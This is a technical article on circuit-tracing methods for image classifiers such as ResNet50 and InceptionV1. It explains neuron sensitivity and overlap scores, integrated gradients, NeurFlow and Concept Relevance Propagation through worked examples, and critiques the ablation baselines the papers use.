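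Roots can be in early or late layers. For ResNet50, the method uses the outputs of the 16 residual blocks, named layer1.0 to layer4.2, which have 15,104 neurons. An average image would be in the top 1% for about 151 of these neurons, but the published examples have only 11, 17 and 20 circuits, perhaps because many roots have no links or belong to another root's circuit. Kwon and colleagues note that raising the cutoff to 10% produces more circuits, but some will be less relevant to the query.

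### Two conditions for a link

To find a root's links, the system sets its activation map to zero and runs the next layer again. If the source is neuron $i$, the Neuron Sensitivity Score measures how far each neuron $j$ in the next layer falls:

$$D_{ij}=\max\big(0,\;a_j-a_j^{(i=0)}\big),\qquad S_{NS}(i,j)=\frac{D_{ij}}{\sum_k D_{ik}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the neuron's activation for the query image and $a_j^{(i=0)}$ is its activation after the ablation. The paper doesn't specify whether these are maximums or averages over the activation map. In ResNet50, the "next layer" is a whole residual block with three convolutions.

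Dividing by the sum makes the targets' scores add up to 1 but hides the size of the source's effect. Falls of 0.02 and 0.01 give the same scores as falls of 2 and 1, so a source with almost no effect on the next layer can still appear to have a strong link. Showing $D_{ij}$ beside the score would prevent this.

A second score, the Semantic Flow Score, compares top images. If $T_i$ is the set of images that activate neuron $i$ most strongly, then

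$$S_{SF}(i,j)=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_i|}$$

This score is the share of the source's top images that are also top images for the target. If all neurons have the same number of top images, it ranks targets in the same order as the Jaccard similarity that Park and colleagues used to group neurons.

Kwon and colleagues added the second score because they found that ablating a neuron can strongly affect seemingly unrelated neurons. The project page for *Granular Concept Circuits* shows a root neuron with two highly sensitive targets. The method keeps the target that shares the root's "fluffy hair" concept and discards the other because its top images are too different from the root's. The discarded neuron's activation also fell when the root was set to zero, so the filter makes the circuit easier to interpret but omits some of the root's effects.

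Each score has its own cutoff. For sensitivity, the system uses the peak-over-threshold method. It takes the scores above a high percentile, fits a generalised Pareto distribution (a standard model for extreme values) to the amounts by which they exceed that percentile, and uses the fit to choose a cutoff. Kwon and colleagues recommend starting from the 90th or 95th percentile. For the overlap of top images, the cutoff is the average score of all neurons in the target layer.

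### The algorithm on a small network

Suppose the query is a photograph of a car, and each neuron has a single activation instead of a map. In the first layer, "wheel" has an activation of 2, and "window" and "circle" each have an activation of 3. "Wheel" is the root. The next layer has three neurons:

$$\text{spoked wheel}=\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5\cdot\text{wheel})$$
$$\text{car}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{wheel}+\text{window})$$
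$$\text{clock}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{circle}-\text{wheel})$$

Each neuron has ten top images. The table shows both scores, with invented numbers for the shared images.

| Target | Activation | With "wheel" at 0 | Fall, clipped at 0 | Sensitivity | Shared top images | Semantic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoked wheel | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Car | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Clock | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

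Three targets are too few to fit a distribution, so this example uses a fixed sensitivity cutoff of 0.3, which "spoked wheel" and "car" pass. The average semantic flow is also 0.3, and only "spoked wheel" reaches that average. The circuit therefore has one link, from "wheel" to "spoked wheel", with a weight of 0.6.

"Spoked wheel" is now the source. The system restores the normal activation of "wheel", sets "spoked wheel" to zero and scores the neurons in the following layer. It continues until no target passes both cutoffs or there are no more layers. It then does the same for the other roots, reusing links it has already calculated.

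The finished circuit is correct but incomplete. It omits that "wheel" also contributes 2 of the 5 units of activation in "car" and lowers the activation of "clock" from 3 to 1.

### Scoreboards, peacocks and repeated neurons

The method found 17 circuits in ResNet50 for the scoreboard photograph. Kwon and colleagues show three of them, which they labeled by hand as sky background, flags and a clock. A method that looked only for evidence of the class "scoreboard" might well miss the sky. Kwon and colleagues' method can also search for circuits that several photographs share, and it found a "radiant" pattern in a daisy and a peacock, and a "wheel" concept in tanks, minibuses and moving vans.

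The peacock example traces a single colour through four blocks. Neurons in layer1.0 respond to blue tones in general, those in layer1.1 and layer1.2 to blue scales and textured blue surfaces, and those in layer2.0 to blue patterns on decorative objects. The sequence is plausible, but it shows blue becoming more specific rather than combining with other features to form a peacock. The labels also depend on four pictures per neuron, selected from its top ten, which could make a neuron look more consistent than it is.

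In another example, from a network trained on 200 bird species, a "red and orange" concept starts on part of the bird and gradually expands to the whole bird. Some of this expansion may come from how the pictures are made. The system enlarges each activation map to the size of the photograph and crops the most active area. Later maps have fewer positions, so even one active position covers more of the bird.

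ResNet50's skip connections also make some links almost automatic. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and the next block's convolutions add nothing to it, the same-numbered neuron in that block also has an activation of 2. Setting the first to zero sets the second to zero too. The two will also have the same top images, so the link can pass both tests even though the block has computed nothing new.

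The diagrams that Kwon and colleagues published for the scoreboard and a window screen contain many such repeats. Neuron 861 appears in all four blocks from layer3.2 to layer3.5, and neurons 1617, 1804, 618 and 1374 each appear in all three blocks of layer4. Neither 861 nor 450, another neuron that repeats in layer3, appears in layer4.0. This fits the explanation, because layer4.0 has twice as many neurons and a convolution on its skip connection, so a neuron's number no longer carries over from layer3.

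A repeated number doesn't prove that the concept stayed the same. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) places neurons in a smaller ResNet on a spectrum from those that mostly pass their input along to those that mostly overwrite it. It also identifies neurons that respond to a feature at more than one size, and argues that the skip connections help build this ability. To see which links involve new computation, one could split each fall into the part from the skip connection and the part from the convolutions. VGG19's circuits would be a useful comparison because it has no skip connections, but the convolutional examples in the paper come from ResNet50.

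### What ablating the circuits does to the class score

To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues ablated all the neurons in them at once and measured the change in the network's output for 100 random ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they ablated the same number of neurons chosen at random, and the same number from outside the circuits. The table gives the average logit, a class score before the network converts scores to probabilities.

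| Network | Unchanged | Random neurons at 0 | Circuits at 0 | Same number outside circuits at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 6.41 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 6.18 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 12.93 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 12.95 | 15.88 |

In ResNet50, ablating the circuits lowers the logit by 10.76, about seven times as much as ablating random neurons. In MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones, the drop is 4.39, less than twice the random one. Across all four networks the circuits' average drop is 8.61, compared with 2.35 for random neurons and 1.60 for neurons outside the circuits. (The paper gives 1.74 for the last of these, and 8.67 for the two ResNets, but its own table implies 1.60 and 11.02.)

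The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter for these photographs. However, the random baseline is easy to beat. Every circuit starts from a neuron that is unusually active for the query, while many random neurons are barely active, so setting them to zero changes little. A better comparison would use neurons from the same layers with similar activations but no links to the roots. Ablating the roots alone would also help. If that lowered the logit nearly as much as ablating the whole circuit, the links would be adding little.

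On a poster for *Granular Concept Circuits*, the researchers conclude that the circuits capture almost all of the necessary signal, because ablating neurons outside them caused only a small drop. That conclusion is too strong. They ablated only as many outside neurons as the circuits contained, so most of the network could still compensate. Testing the claim would require keeping the circuits and ablating everything else.

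In the appendix, Kwon and colleagues vary the percentile used for the sensitivity cutoff in ResNet50 from 95 to 60. Lower percentiles let more neurons into the circuits, but they found that the drop in the logit after ablation stayed largely the same, and suggest that only a small part of the network is actively involved with any one photograph. The results are hard to check. The table gives the logit after ablation for only four of the five settings. Three of these values are between 6.41 and 6.92, and the other is 10.42. The table also gives an average drop of 5.66, though the drop is above 6 in all four settings. The unchanged network's logit varies between 16.52 and 17.28. The cutoff can't affect that logit, so the settings probably used different photographs.

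The same appendix reports results for three transformers, a different kind of network, using accuracy instead of logits. Ablating the circuits lowered accuracy by an average of 33.85 percentage points, compared with 0.81 points for ablating random neurons.

Kwon and colleagues also tested the links themselves. When they removed links in order of sensitivity, strongest first, the network's performance fell, and when they added links back in the same order, it rose. This is better evidence for the sensitivity score than ablating whole neurons. But they ran this experiment only on the last block of ResNet50, so it doesn't test early links such as those in the peacock circuit. A gradient-based method for finding visual circuits, which works backward from the output, did slightly better on this test.

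They also asked 33 people to rate the circuits. The average score out of 5 was 3.65 for relevance to the query, 4.0 for covering diverse concepts and 4.45 for representing what several queries had in common. Over 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than Visual Concept Connectome, a method based on concept vectors. The approval for the connections isn't surprising, since the method keeps only links between neurons with overlapping top images, and people looked at those same images. The paper reports no ratings for random circuits, so it's unclear how much lower they would have scored.

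### Inhibition disappears

The sensitivity score sets every negative value to zero, so, like Summit's influence measure, it doesn't capture inhibition. Kwon and colleagues do this to focus on positive relationships and don't discuss what it leaves out.

One of the paper's examples shows why inhibition matters. ResNet50 misclassified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Setting the neurons of a circuit with soccer-ball features to zero raised the logit for schipperke. Those neurons had been inhibiting the correct class, an effect that the link score discards.

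Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *What is Missing?* that such effects are common. For each neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the top 100 images and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each one. Some patches were random, and others came from images that activate the neuron most or least. The table shows the average activation.

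| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered the average activation by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50, compared with about 10% for random patches. So the drop comes mostly from what the patches show rather than from the disruption of pasting something into a photograph. Hesse and colleagues also found that neurons important for a particular class are often inhibited by features of similar classes. For example, features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, inhibit one neuron that helps detect Border Collies.

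Keeping the negative scores would therefore only partly solve the problem. In a photograph of a Border Collie, neurons for Leonberger features are mostly inactive, so ablating them changes nothing. Finding the inhibitory link would require testing photographs of Leonbergers to see whether the Border Collie neuron's activation rises when the Leonberger neurons are set to zero.

Discarding inhibition can also make a longer chain misleading. Suppose "wheel" contributes 2 to neuron A and 2 to neuron C, and neuron B adds A and subtracts C. Ablating "wheel" lowers both A and C by 2, so B doesn't change. But ablating A alone lowers B, so if the top images overlap, the circuit shows "wheel" leading to A and A leading to B. It omits the negative link from C, even though that link cancels the effect of "wheel" on B. Measuring the root's effect on every neuron in its circuit would reveal this and need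 only one extra run of the network per root.

### One neuron at a time

Ablating neurons separately can miss what they do together. Suppose two "dog face" neurons, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both have an activation of 1, and the next block computes

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

When both neurons are active, $y=2-1=1$. Setting either one alone to zero still gives $y=1-0=1$, so neither gets a link. Setting both to zero gives $y=0$, so the target depends entirely on the pair, although the sensitivity scores show no dependence.

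Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that testing combinations of neurons would give a fuller account of causes, and they describe their score as a first-order approximation. A layer of 1,024 neurons has $2^{1024}$ combinations, too many to test them all. One could instead group neurons that detect the same concept, as Park and colleagues do, and ablate each group as a unit. This would need fewer runs than ablating every neuron separately, and it would find the link in this example if both neurons were in the same group.

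### When parts combine into something new

The overlap requirement is the method's most serious limitation for studying how a network builds complex concepts. Like NeuroCartography's map, the method can miss a link between a simple concept and a complex one that depends on it, because their top images differ. This is why the link from "wheel" to "car" disappeared in the small network above. A link from "wheel" to a more specific kind of wheel easily meets the requirement, so the method may favour concepts that stay the same or become more specific over parts that combine into something new.

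The strength of this bias depends on the cutoff, and an average can be a very low cutoff. Suppose each neuron has 100 top images, and of 1,000 targets, 950 share none with the source and 50 share 20 each. The average score is 0.01, so a target that shares just two images will pass. "Wheel" and "car" might well have two images in common. But if most targets share some images with the source, the cutoff is higher and the link between "wheel" and "car" could miss it.

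Kwon and colleagues warn that a strict cutoff could remove valid links, so they use the average. But they are concerned with polysemantic neurons and don't discuss parts and wholes. They treat low overlap as a sign that two neurons are unrelated in meaning. This is often reasonable for two neurons in the same layer, but less so when one detects a part of what the other detects.

One could easily measure the bias by listing the links that pass the sensitivity test but fail the overlap test, then counting how many connect a part to a whole. The car detector in InceptionV1's mixed4c would be a good first case, because its weights already show that it combines wheels and windows.

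## Tracing a high-level concept back to its sources

The method in *Granular Concept Circuits* starts from an active neuron, such as a wheel detector, and searches for later neurons that depend on it. A researcher who finds an unexpected wheel detection in a photograph instead wants to know what produced the detection.

Forward and backward traces can rank the same link differently. Suppose a "wheel" neuron has an activation of 10, of which "circle" contributes 6, "spokes" 3.5 and "edge" 0.5. Suppose also that "edge" contributes at most 0.1 to any other neuron. In a forward trace from "edge", the link to "wheel" is the strongest. In a backward trace from "wheel", the same link accounts for only 5% of the activation and would probably not appear.

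Tracing forward and tracing backward also take different amounts of computation. Setting one neuron to zero and running the next layer shows its effect on every later neuron at once. Going backward this way takes one run for every possible source, or 512 runs for a neuron in mixed4c. Gradients take much less computation. The gradient of "wheel" with respect to a source is the rate at which "wheel" changes when the source changes slightly, and one backward pass gives this rate for every source. Most backward methods therefore use gradients or something similar.

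### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes small changes, so it can miss a source that matters. The two duplicate "dog face" neurons from the previous section, each with an activation of 1, are an example. The later neuron computes

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

Like ablating one of them, a slight change in either input leaves $y$ at 1, so both gradients are 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient over a path instead. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, which stands for the absence of a signal, and runs in a straight line to the actual input $x$. The attribution to input $i$ is

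$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero, the dog-face inputs at point $\alpha$ on the path are both $\alpha$. Their sum is $2\alpha$, so $y$ rises until $\alpha=0.5$ and stays at 1 after that. The gradient for each input is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Each input changes by 1, so each neuron gets an attribution of $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.

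The two attributions add up to 1, the full change in $y$. Integrated gradients always have this property, called completeness, which is useful for checking the calculation. A program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value.

When a neuron needs two inputs, integrated gradients can give one of them no attribution. Suppose "car" equals the smaller of "wheel" and "window", which a network can compute as $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. If "wheel" is 1 and "window" is 3 in a photograph, "wheel" is the smaller input all along the integration path. It therefore gets the entire attribution of 1 and "window" gets 0, even though removing the windows would reduce "car" to 0.

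| Method | Two "dog face" neurons | "Wheel" and "window" |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Ablating one neuron at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same minimum function to compare it with integrated gradients, and say the choice between the two results is somewhat subjective. For tracing how parts combine, the Shapley–Shubik result seems better, since "car" needs both parts. But a layer of 512 neurons has far too many possible orders to try them all.

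Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a few reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under other sets of requirements. These proofs don't guarantee that an attribution predicts the effect of ablation, as the "window" example shows.

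Between layers, the inputs are activations instead of pixels, and a common baseline sets the whole earlier layer to zero. Without biases, every later activation scales in proportion to the earlier layer, so the gradient is the same all along the path and integrated gradients reduce to activation times gradient. Integrated gradients are therefore worth the extra computation only where biases make a neuron switch on or level off, as the −1 does in the dog-face example.

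*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) uses a different path to apply integrated gradients to an intermediate layer. It moves the input image along a path and uses the earlier layers to compute the activations at each step. If the baseline is a black image, these are the activations that darkened photographs produce. This avoids scaled-down activations that perhaps no image would produce, but it requires running the earlier layers at every step.

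### Which neurons define a concept

NeurFlow uses integrated gradients to trace a class back through the network. Cao and colleagues define a neuron's concept as the set of 50 image patches that activate it most. They judge which earlier neurons matter to a target neuron by how this set would change without them.

For a "wheel" neuron, one removes some neurons from the layer below, runs all the patches again and makes a new list of 50. If only 10 of the original patches are still on it, the overlap is 10/50, or 0.2. If 48 remain, it is 0.96 and the removed neurons hardly mattered. The target's core concept neurons are the set that minimises this overlap:

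$$S_a=\arg\min_{|S|\le\tau}\big|V_a^{\,\text{without }S}\cap V_a\big|$$

$V_a$ is the original set of patches for neuron $a$, and $\tau$ is the maximum number of neurons to remove, normally 16. Searching for the best set directly is infeasible because there are about $8\times10^{29}$ ways to choose 16 neurons out of 512.

Cao and colleagues therefore score each earlier neuron $s$ separately with integrated gradients, using a baseline of zero and $N=50$ steps:

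$$T(a,s)=\sum_{v\in V_a}\sum_p x_{s,p}(v)\,\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\,y_a\!\big(\tfrac nN x(v)\big)}{\partial x_{s,p}}$$

Here $x(v)$ is the earlier layer's activations for patch $v$, $x_{s,p}$ is the activation of neuron $s$ at position $p$, and $y_a$ is the sum of the target's activation map. The method keeps the 16 neurons with the largest absolute scores, so it can include strong inhibitors, unlike Summit or *Granular Concept Circuits*.

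The score can still miss the inhibitors that matter most to the definition. Suppose a "clock hand" neuron inhibits the "wheel" neuron on patches that show clocks. Without it, clocks would replace wheels among the top patches for "wheel", so it should be a core concept neuron. But the score uses only the original 50 patches, which show wheels, so "clock hand" is inactive on them and scores 0. Conversely, a neuron that adds 5 to the target's activation for every patch has a high score, although removing it leaves the ranking of the patches unchanged. Adding the patches ranked just below the top 50 would help identify inhibitors like "clock hand".

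### From neurons to a concept circuit

NeurFlow repeats this search layer by layer, starting from the class score. If a target's top patches fall into several semantic groups, such as cat faces and cat legs, NeurFlow gives each group its own edges. An edge's weight is the source's score on that group's patches, divided by the sum of the absolute scores of all core concept neurons.

For example, if "whiskers", "fur" and "grass" score 6, 3 and −1 on the cat-face patches, their edges have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. For the cat-leg patches, "whiskers" might have a weight of 0. Keeping the two sets of patches separate makes the edges of a polysemantic neuron much easier to interpret. However, the weights would be the same whether the 16 neurons accounted for nearly all of the target's activation or only a tenth of it. By completeness, the scores of all the neurons in the layer add up to the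 target's change from baseline, so a tool could easily display how much of that change the selected neurons explain.

After grouping the neurons, Cao and colleagues add up the edge weights between each pair of groups. Unlike NeuroCartography's average, this sum doesn't put groups of duplicates at a disadvantage. But it can still hide effects, because an excitatory edge and an inhibitory edge of the same size cancel out.

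GPT-4o, a language model that can also process images, then labels the groups and describes how they combine. In the published circuit for "great white shark", GPT-4o matches features of lower groups with features of higher ones. These descriptions add little evidence for the links, because GPT-4o is prompted with the claim that the lower-level features combine to form the higher-level one, although it is also allowed to answer that nothing matches. Including pairs of groups with no edge between them would show how readily GPT-4o invents a connection.

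### How well NeurFlow's choices hold up

Cao and colleagues tested NeurFlow on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). In each layer, they chose 50 target neurons and compared the core concept neurons with 100 random sets of the same size, for sizes of 10, 30 and 50. In every case, removing the core concept neurons changed the target's top patches more on average than removing a random set. Occasionally a random set changed them more, but by a negligible amount.

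Random sets are again a weak baseline. A stronger one is the 16 neurons with the largest weights into the target, an approach that Cao and colleagues attribute to earlier work on circuits. Across 100 target neurons, NeurFlow's average overlap was lower than this baseline's by 0.082 in ResNet50 and 0.013 in GoogLeNet. With 50 top patches, this amounts to about four patches in ResNet50 and less than one in GoogLeNet. For adjacent layers of GoogLeNet, choosing neurons by weight therefore works almost as well. The main advantage of integrated gradients is that they also work across a whole residual block, where no single weight connects the two neurons.

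Another experiment measured accuracy for 50 randomly chosen classes. Masking the core concept neurons lowered accuracy much more than masking the same number of random neurons. In GoogLeNet's mixed5a, masking the core concept neurons reduced accuracy almost to 0, while random masking had little effect. The number of masked neurons may be fairly large, because 16 neurons in mixed5b with 16 sources each can involve up to 256 of the 832 neurons in mixed5a, but this alone doesn't explain the result, since the random control masked just as many.

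Cao and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the core concept neurons and masking the rest. This preserved accuracy much better than keeping random neurons, especially with 16 sources per target instead of 4 or 8. Adding 50% more neurons made almost no difference in ResNet50. In GoogLeNet, it improved performance by 25% at mixed5b in the most severe version of the test, so 16 neurons were not always enough.

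The accuracy figures probably come only from photographs of the traced class. If so, this test is also easier than it looks, because a network left with only its "bee" neurons could do well on photographs of bees by calling everything a bee. Running the same reduced network on photographs of flies and flowers would show whether it can still distinguish them from bees.

The last main test checked how well the scores predict the effect of removing neurons. For ten target neurons, Cao and colleagues removed 500 random combinations of earlier neurons and compared the change in top patches with the sum of the absolute scores. For single neurons, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer they tested and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for about 36% of the variation, so the score is useful for finding candidates but a poor substitute for removing a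 particular neuron and measuring the effect. The correlation was weaker for larger combinations, probably because adding up separate scores ignores how neurons work together. Integrated gradients did better than most alternatives, including saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation, and about as well as Gradient SHAP, a related method.

### Bees, petals and green backgrounds

Cao and colleagues used a concept circuit to investigate why ResNet50 sometimes detects bees in images that contain none. Kim and colleagues (2024) had looked for common words in captions of the network's predictions and concluded that it associates flower petals with the class "bee". This association is a correlation, since photographs of bees often contain flowers.

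The circuit for "bee" had three groups of neurons in layer4.2, the last block before the classifier. Their top patches showed pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most photographs that the network misclassified as "bee" strongly activated the petal and green-background groups. When Cao and colleagues masked all the neurons in these groups, the probabilities changed drastically and the prediction was no longer "bee". Masking random neurons had a negligible effect.

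They also checked the labels by masking each group of neurons and finding the images whose "bee" score fell most. These images did contain petals or green backgrounds. This is better evidence than the captions because it shows that the network uses these neurons to predict "bee" and identifies a cause that Kim and colleagues hadn't mentioned.

The experiment supports the last step of the trace more than the earlier steps. NeurFlow chose these neurons for their large contributions to the "bee" score, so masking them was bound to affect it, and the comparison with random neurons makes the effect look more surprising than it is. The result also doesn't show how earlier layers detect petals. To test this, one could mask a source of the petal group in an earlier layer and see whether the petal group's activation falls before the "bee" score does.

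### Concept Relevance Propagation

A backward trace can also start with a prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the neurons in each earlier layer in turn. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) extended LRP to follow only the relevance that passes through one chosen neuron.

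If input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, and all inputs together contribute $z_j$, then input $i$ receives

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

Suppose a "car" neuron has a relevance of 5 for the class "sports car", and "wheel" and "window" contribute 6 and 4 to its activation. "Wheel" receives 6/10 of the relevance, or 3, and "window" receives the other 2. A "bicycle" neuron has a relevance of −1 because it counts against the class. "Wheel" contributes 4 to its activation and "handlebar" contributes 1, so "wheel" receives −0.8. Ordinary LRP adds 3 and −0.8 to give "wheel" a relevance of 2.2, which mixes its roles in detecting cars and bicycles.

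Concept Relevance Propagation sets the relevance of every neuron in the layer except the chosen one to zero before passing relevance back to earlier layers. If the chosen neuron represents "car", the "wheel" neuron has a relevance of 3. One can also choose a second neuron in an earlier layer to trace the relevance that passes through both. Adding up the relevance over all positions gives one number for each link between two neurons.

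Using a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, Achtibat and colleagues traced the relevance of an "animal on branch" neuron in VGG-16 back to neurons for horizontal wood, brown knobbly textures, colourful feathers and colourful threads. Here different parts combine into a new concept, whereas the peacock trace was a sequence of increasingly specific blues. A method that required the neurons to share top images might well have missed the wood or feather neurons.

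The basic rule can inflate relevance values when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 6 and −5, the total is 1, and the rule splits a relevance of 5 into 30 for the first input and −25 for the second. Concept Relevance Propagation also works with modified rules, so an implementation doesn't have to use the basic rule everywhere.

Sundararajan and colleagues raise another objection, that LRP can give different results for two networks that always produce the same output. For inputs that are never negative, one such pair is

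$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-1),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-x_2\big)$$

At $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, $f$ and $g$ both equal 1. The basic rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Some dependence on the network's internal route is reasonable, since someone tracing a concept may want to know that route. But the difference here comes from how the rule ignores biases at each step, which is a poor reason for a link to become stronger.

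### A watermark on a safe

Achtibat and colleagues used ablation to test a trace in a version of VGG-16. In one photograph, part of the evidence for the class "safe" came from a watermark across the middle. They found the 20 neurons in a late layer that were most relevant in the watermark region and set them to zero one after another. The network's confidence changed, but these neurons were not decisive, so the network must also have used other features of the safe.

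They then searched for other classes in which one of these neurons, number 361, was highly relevant. It responded to watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, among others. It also helped detect a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Removing the neuron to stop the network from relying on watermarks could therefore harm its recognition of pumas and spiders' webs, which a trace for the class "safe" alone would not have revealed.

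In another example, several neurons in a late layer responded to buttons and had similar activation maps for the same photographs. For a remote control, the neurons that represented round buttons had positive relevance, while one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the pattern was nearly reversed. Clustering neurons by where they are active could put all of these in one "button" group, and the group's total effect would hide the network's distinction between round buttons and keyboard keys.

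In a study on Mechanical Turk, 25 people per method judged whether a black border had influenced a classifier. With Concept Relevance Propagation, they were right 89.1% of the time when the border had mattered and 72.6% when it hadn't. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. People who saw pixel-level integrated gradients did about as well as guessing (53.7% and 49.7%) but reported the highest confidence. The study supports showing people concepts as well as highlighted pixels, though it didn't test whether people could judge links between layers.

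### Finding a circuit from a few photographs

NeurFlow and Concept Relevance Propagation both start from a chosen output or neuron. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start from example photographs of a concept. Their method, Cross-Layer Attribution, scores each pair of neurons in successive layers by activation times gradient, averaged over the photographs:

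$$A_{mn}=\frac1{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}|a_m|\,\frac{\partial\lVert a_n\rVert_2}{\partial a_m}$$

$X$ is the set of photographs, $a_m$ is the earlier neuron's activation, and $\lVert a_n\rVert_2$ is the size of the later neuron's activation map (the square root of the sum of its squared values). A source gets a high score only if it has a high activation and strongly influences the later neuron.

The method selects a fixed number of neurons, $k$, in each layer. It starts with the neurons that have the highest total scores in the first layer, then picks those in each later layer with the strongest links to the ones already chosen. It then goes back towards the input, choosing again in each layer according to the links to the layer above. It repeats the forward and backward passes until the selection stops changing.

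With 100 photographs of cars and $k=5$, the method found all four neurons of the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had identified by hand: the car detector in mixed4c and its three inputs in mixed4b. Their agreement is good evidence that both approaches found something real, since one used photographs and the other used weights. The automatic circuit also included other car neurons, some of them in mixed4d. The mixed4d neurons are hard to reconcile with the finding that this layer spreads cars over neurons that are mainly dog detectors. Ranking the new neurons' responses to dogs as well as cars would help resolve this.

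To test whether such circuits affect predictions, Rajaram and colleagues made a dataset called CatFish, in which each image shows two objects side by side on a plain background. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 to recognise 20 pairs, such as "tabby-pajama" and "sportscar-loafer", so they knew in advance which concepts should combine to form each class.

The researchers used 25 images to find a circuit for each object, then cut the circuit by setting the neurons in its first layer to zero. They let this change affect only the circuit's neurons in the next layer and restored that layer's other neurons to their normal activations. Cutting circuits made of random neurons or neurons with large weights had a negligible effect on accuracy. Cutting circuits made of the most active neurons had a significant effect, and cutting those found by Cross-Layer Attribution had a much larger one. The comparison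 with the most active neurons shows that activity alone doesn't explain the result.

The network's mistakes after a circuit is cut are more informative than the fall in accuracy. With the sports-car circuit cut, the network was about equally likely to label a "sportscar-loafer" image as any of the classes that contain a loafer. Apparently it could no longer detect the car but could still detect the shoe. Accuracy rose slightly on classes that didn't contain the object whose circuit was cut. The circuits for whole classes also overlapped heavily with the combined circuits of their two objects.

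CatFish tests how a network combines two objects that it already recognises. It provides less evidence about how a network combines a wheel and a window into a car, because the parts of a car have to be in the right places. The plain background also makes the test easier than real photographs would, since a circuit found from ordinary pictures of cars may include neurons that respond to roads.

In the original InceptionV1, Rajaram and colleagues replaced activations along the car circuit with activations from a photograph of a banana. This changed the output for sports cars more than doing the same to circuits chosen by weights, by attribution from the output, or at random. They also removed a text-detecting circuit from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to stop misleading words from affecting how it classified traffic lights. Accuracy on the misleading images rose from 3%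 to 87%. They tried several layers and circuit sizes, so 87% may be slightly too high if they picked the best setting on the same images.

Cross-Layer Attribution uses the gradient at the actual photograph, so it would give no link to either of the duplicate "dog face" neurons. It also selects only the neurons with the highest scores, so it leaves out inhibitors. Rajaram and colleagues consider its main limitation to be that it selects a fixed number of neurons per layer. Some layers may need three neurons to represent a concept and others thirty.

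### Newer methods for tracing backward

In 2025, the same year as NeurFlow, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle presented *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*. Their method extracts the connections involved in computing each output category of convolutional networks such as AlexNet. Its circuits consist of connections rather than neurons, so a polysemantic neuron can belong to the circuits of two categories through different connections.

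Much of the other recent work concerns language models, where researchers also choose between removing parts and estimating their effects. *Mechanist* (2026) describes ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, and EAP-IG, which scores them with integrated gradients. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a third method, which works backward from the output and measures how closely each incoming vector resembles the total at a given point. This method needs only one forward pass and is roughly 100 times faster than ACDC.

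This approach also avoids having to choose a contrasting input. When a language model completes a range of years, the circuit can change substantially depending on whether the contrasting year ends in "00" or "01". Tracing circuits in an image model has a similar problem, because the circuit for a car may differ depending on whether the baseline is zero activations or a banana. Repeating a trace with several baselines would show which links depend on the choice of baseline.

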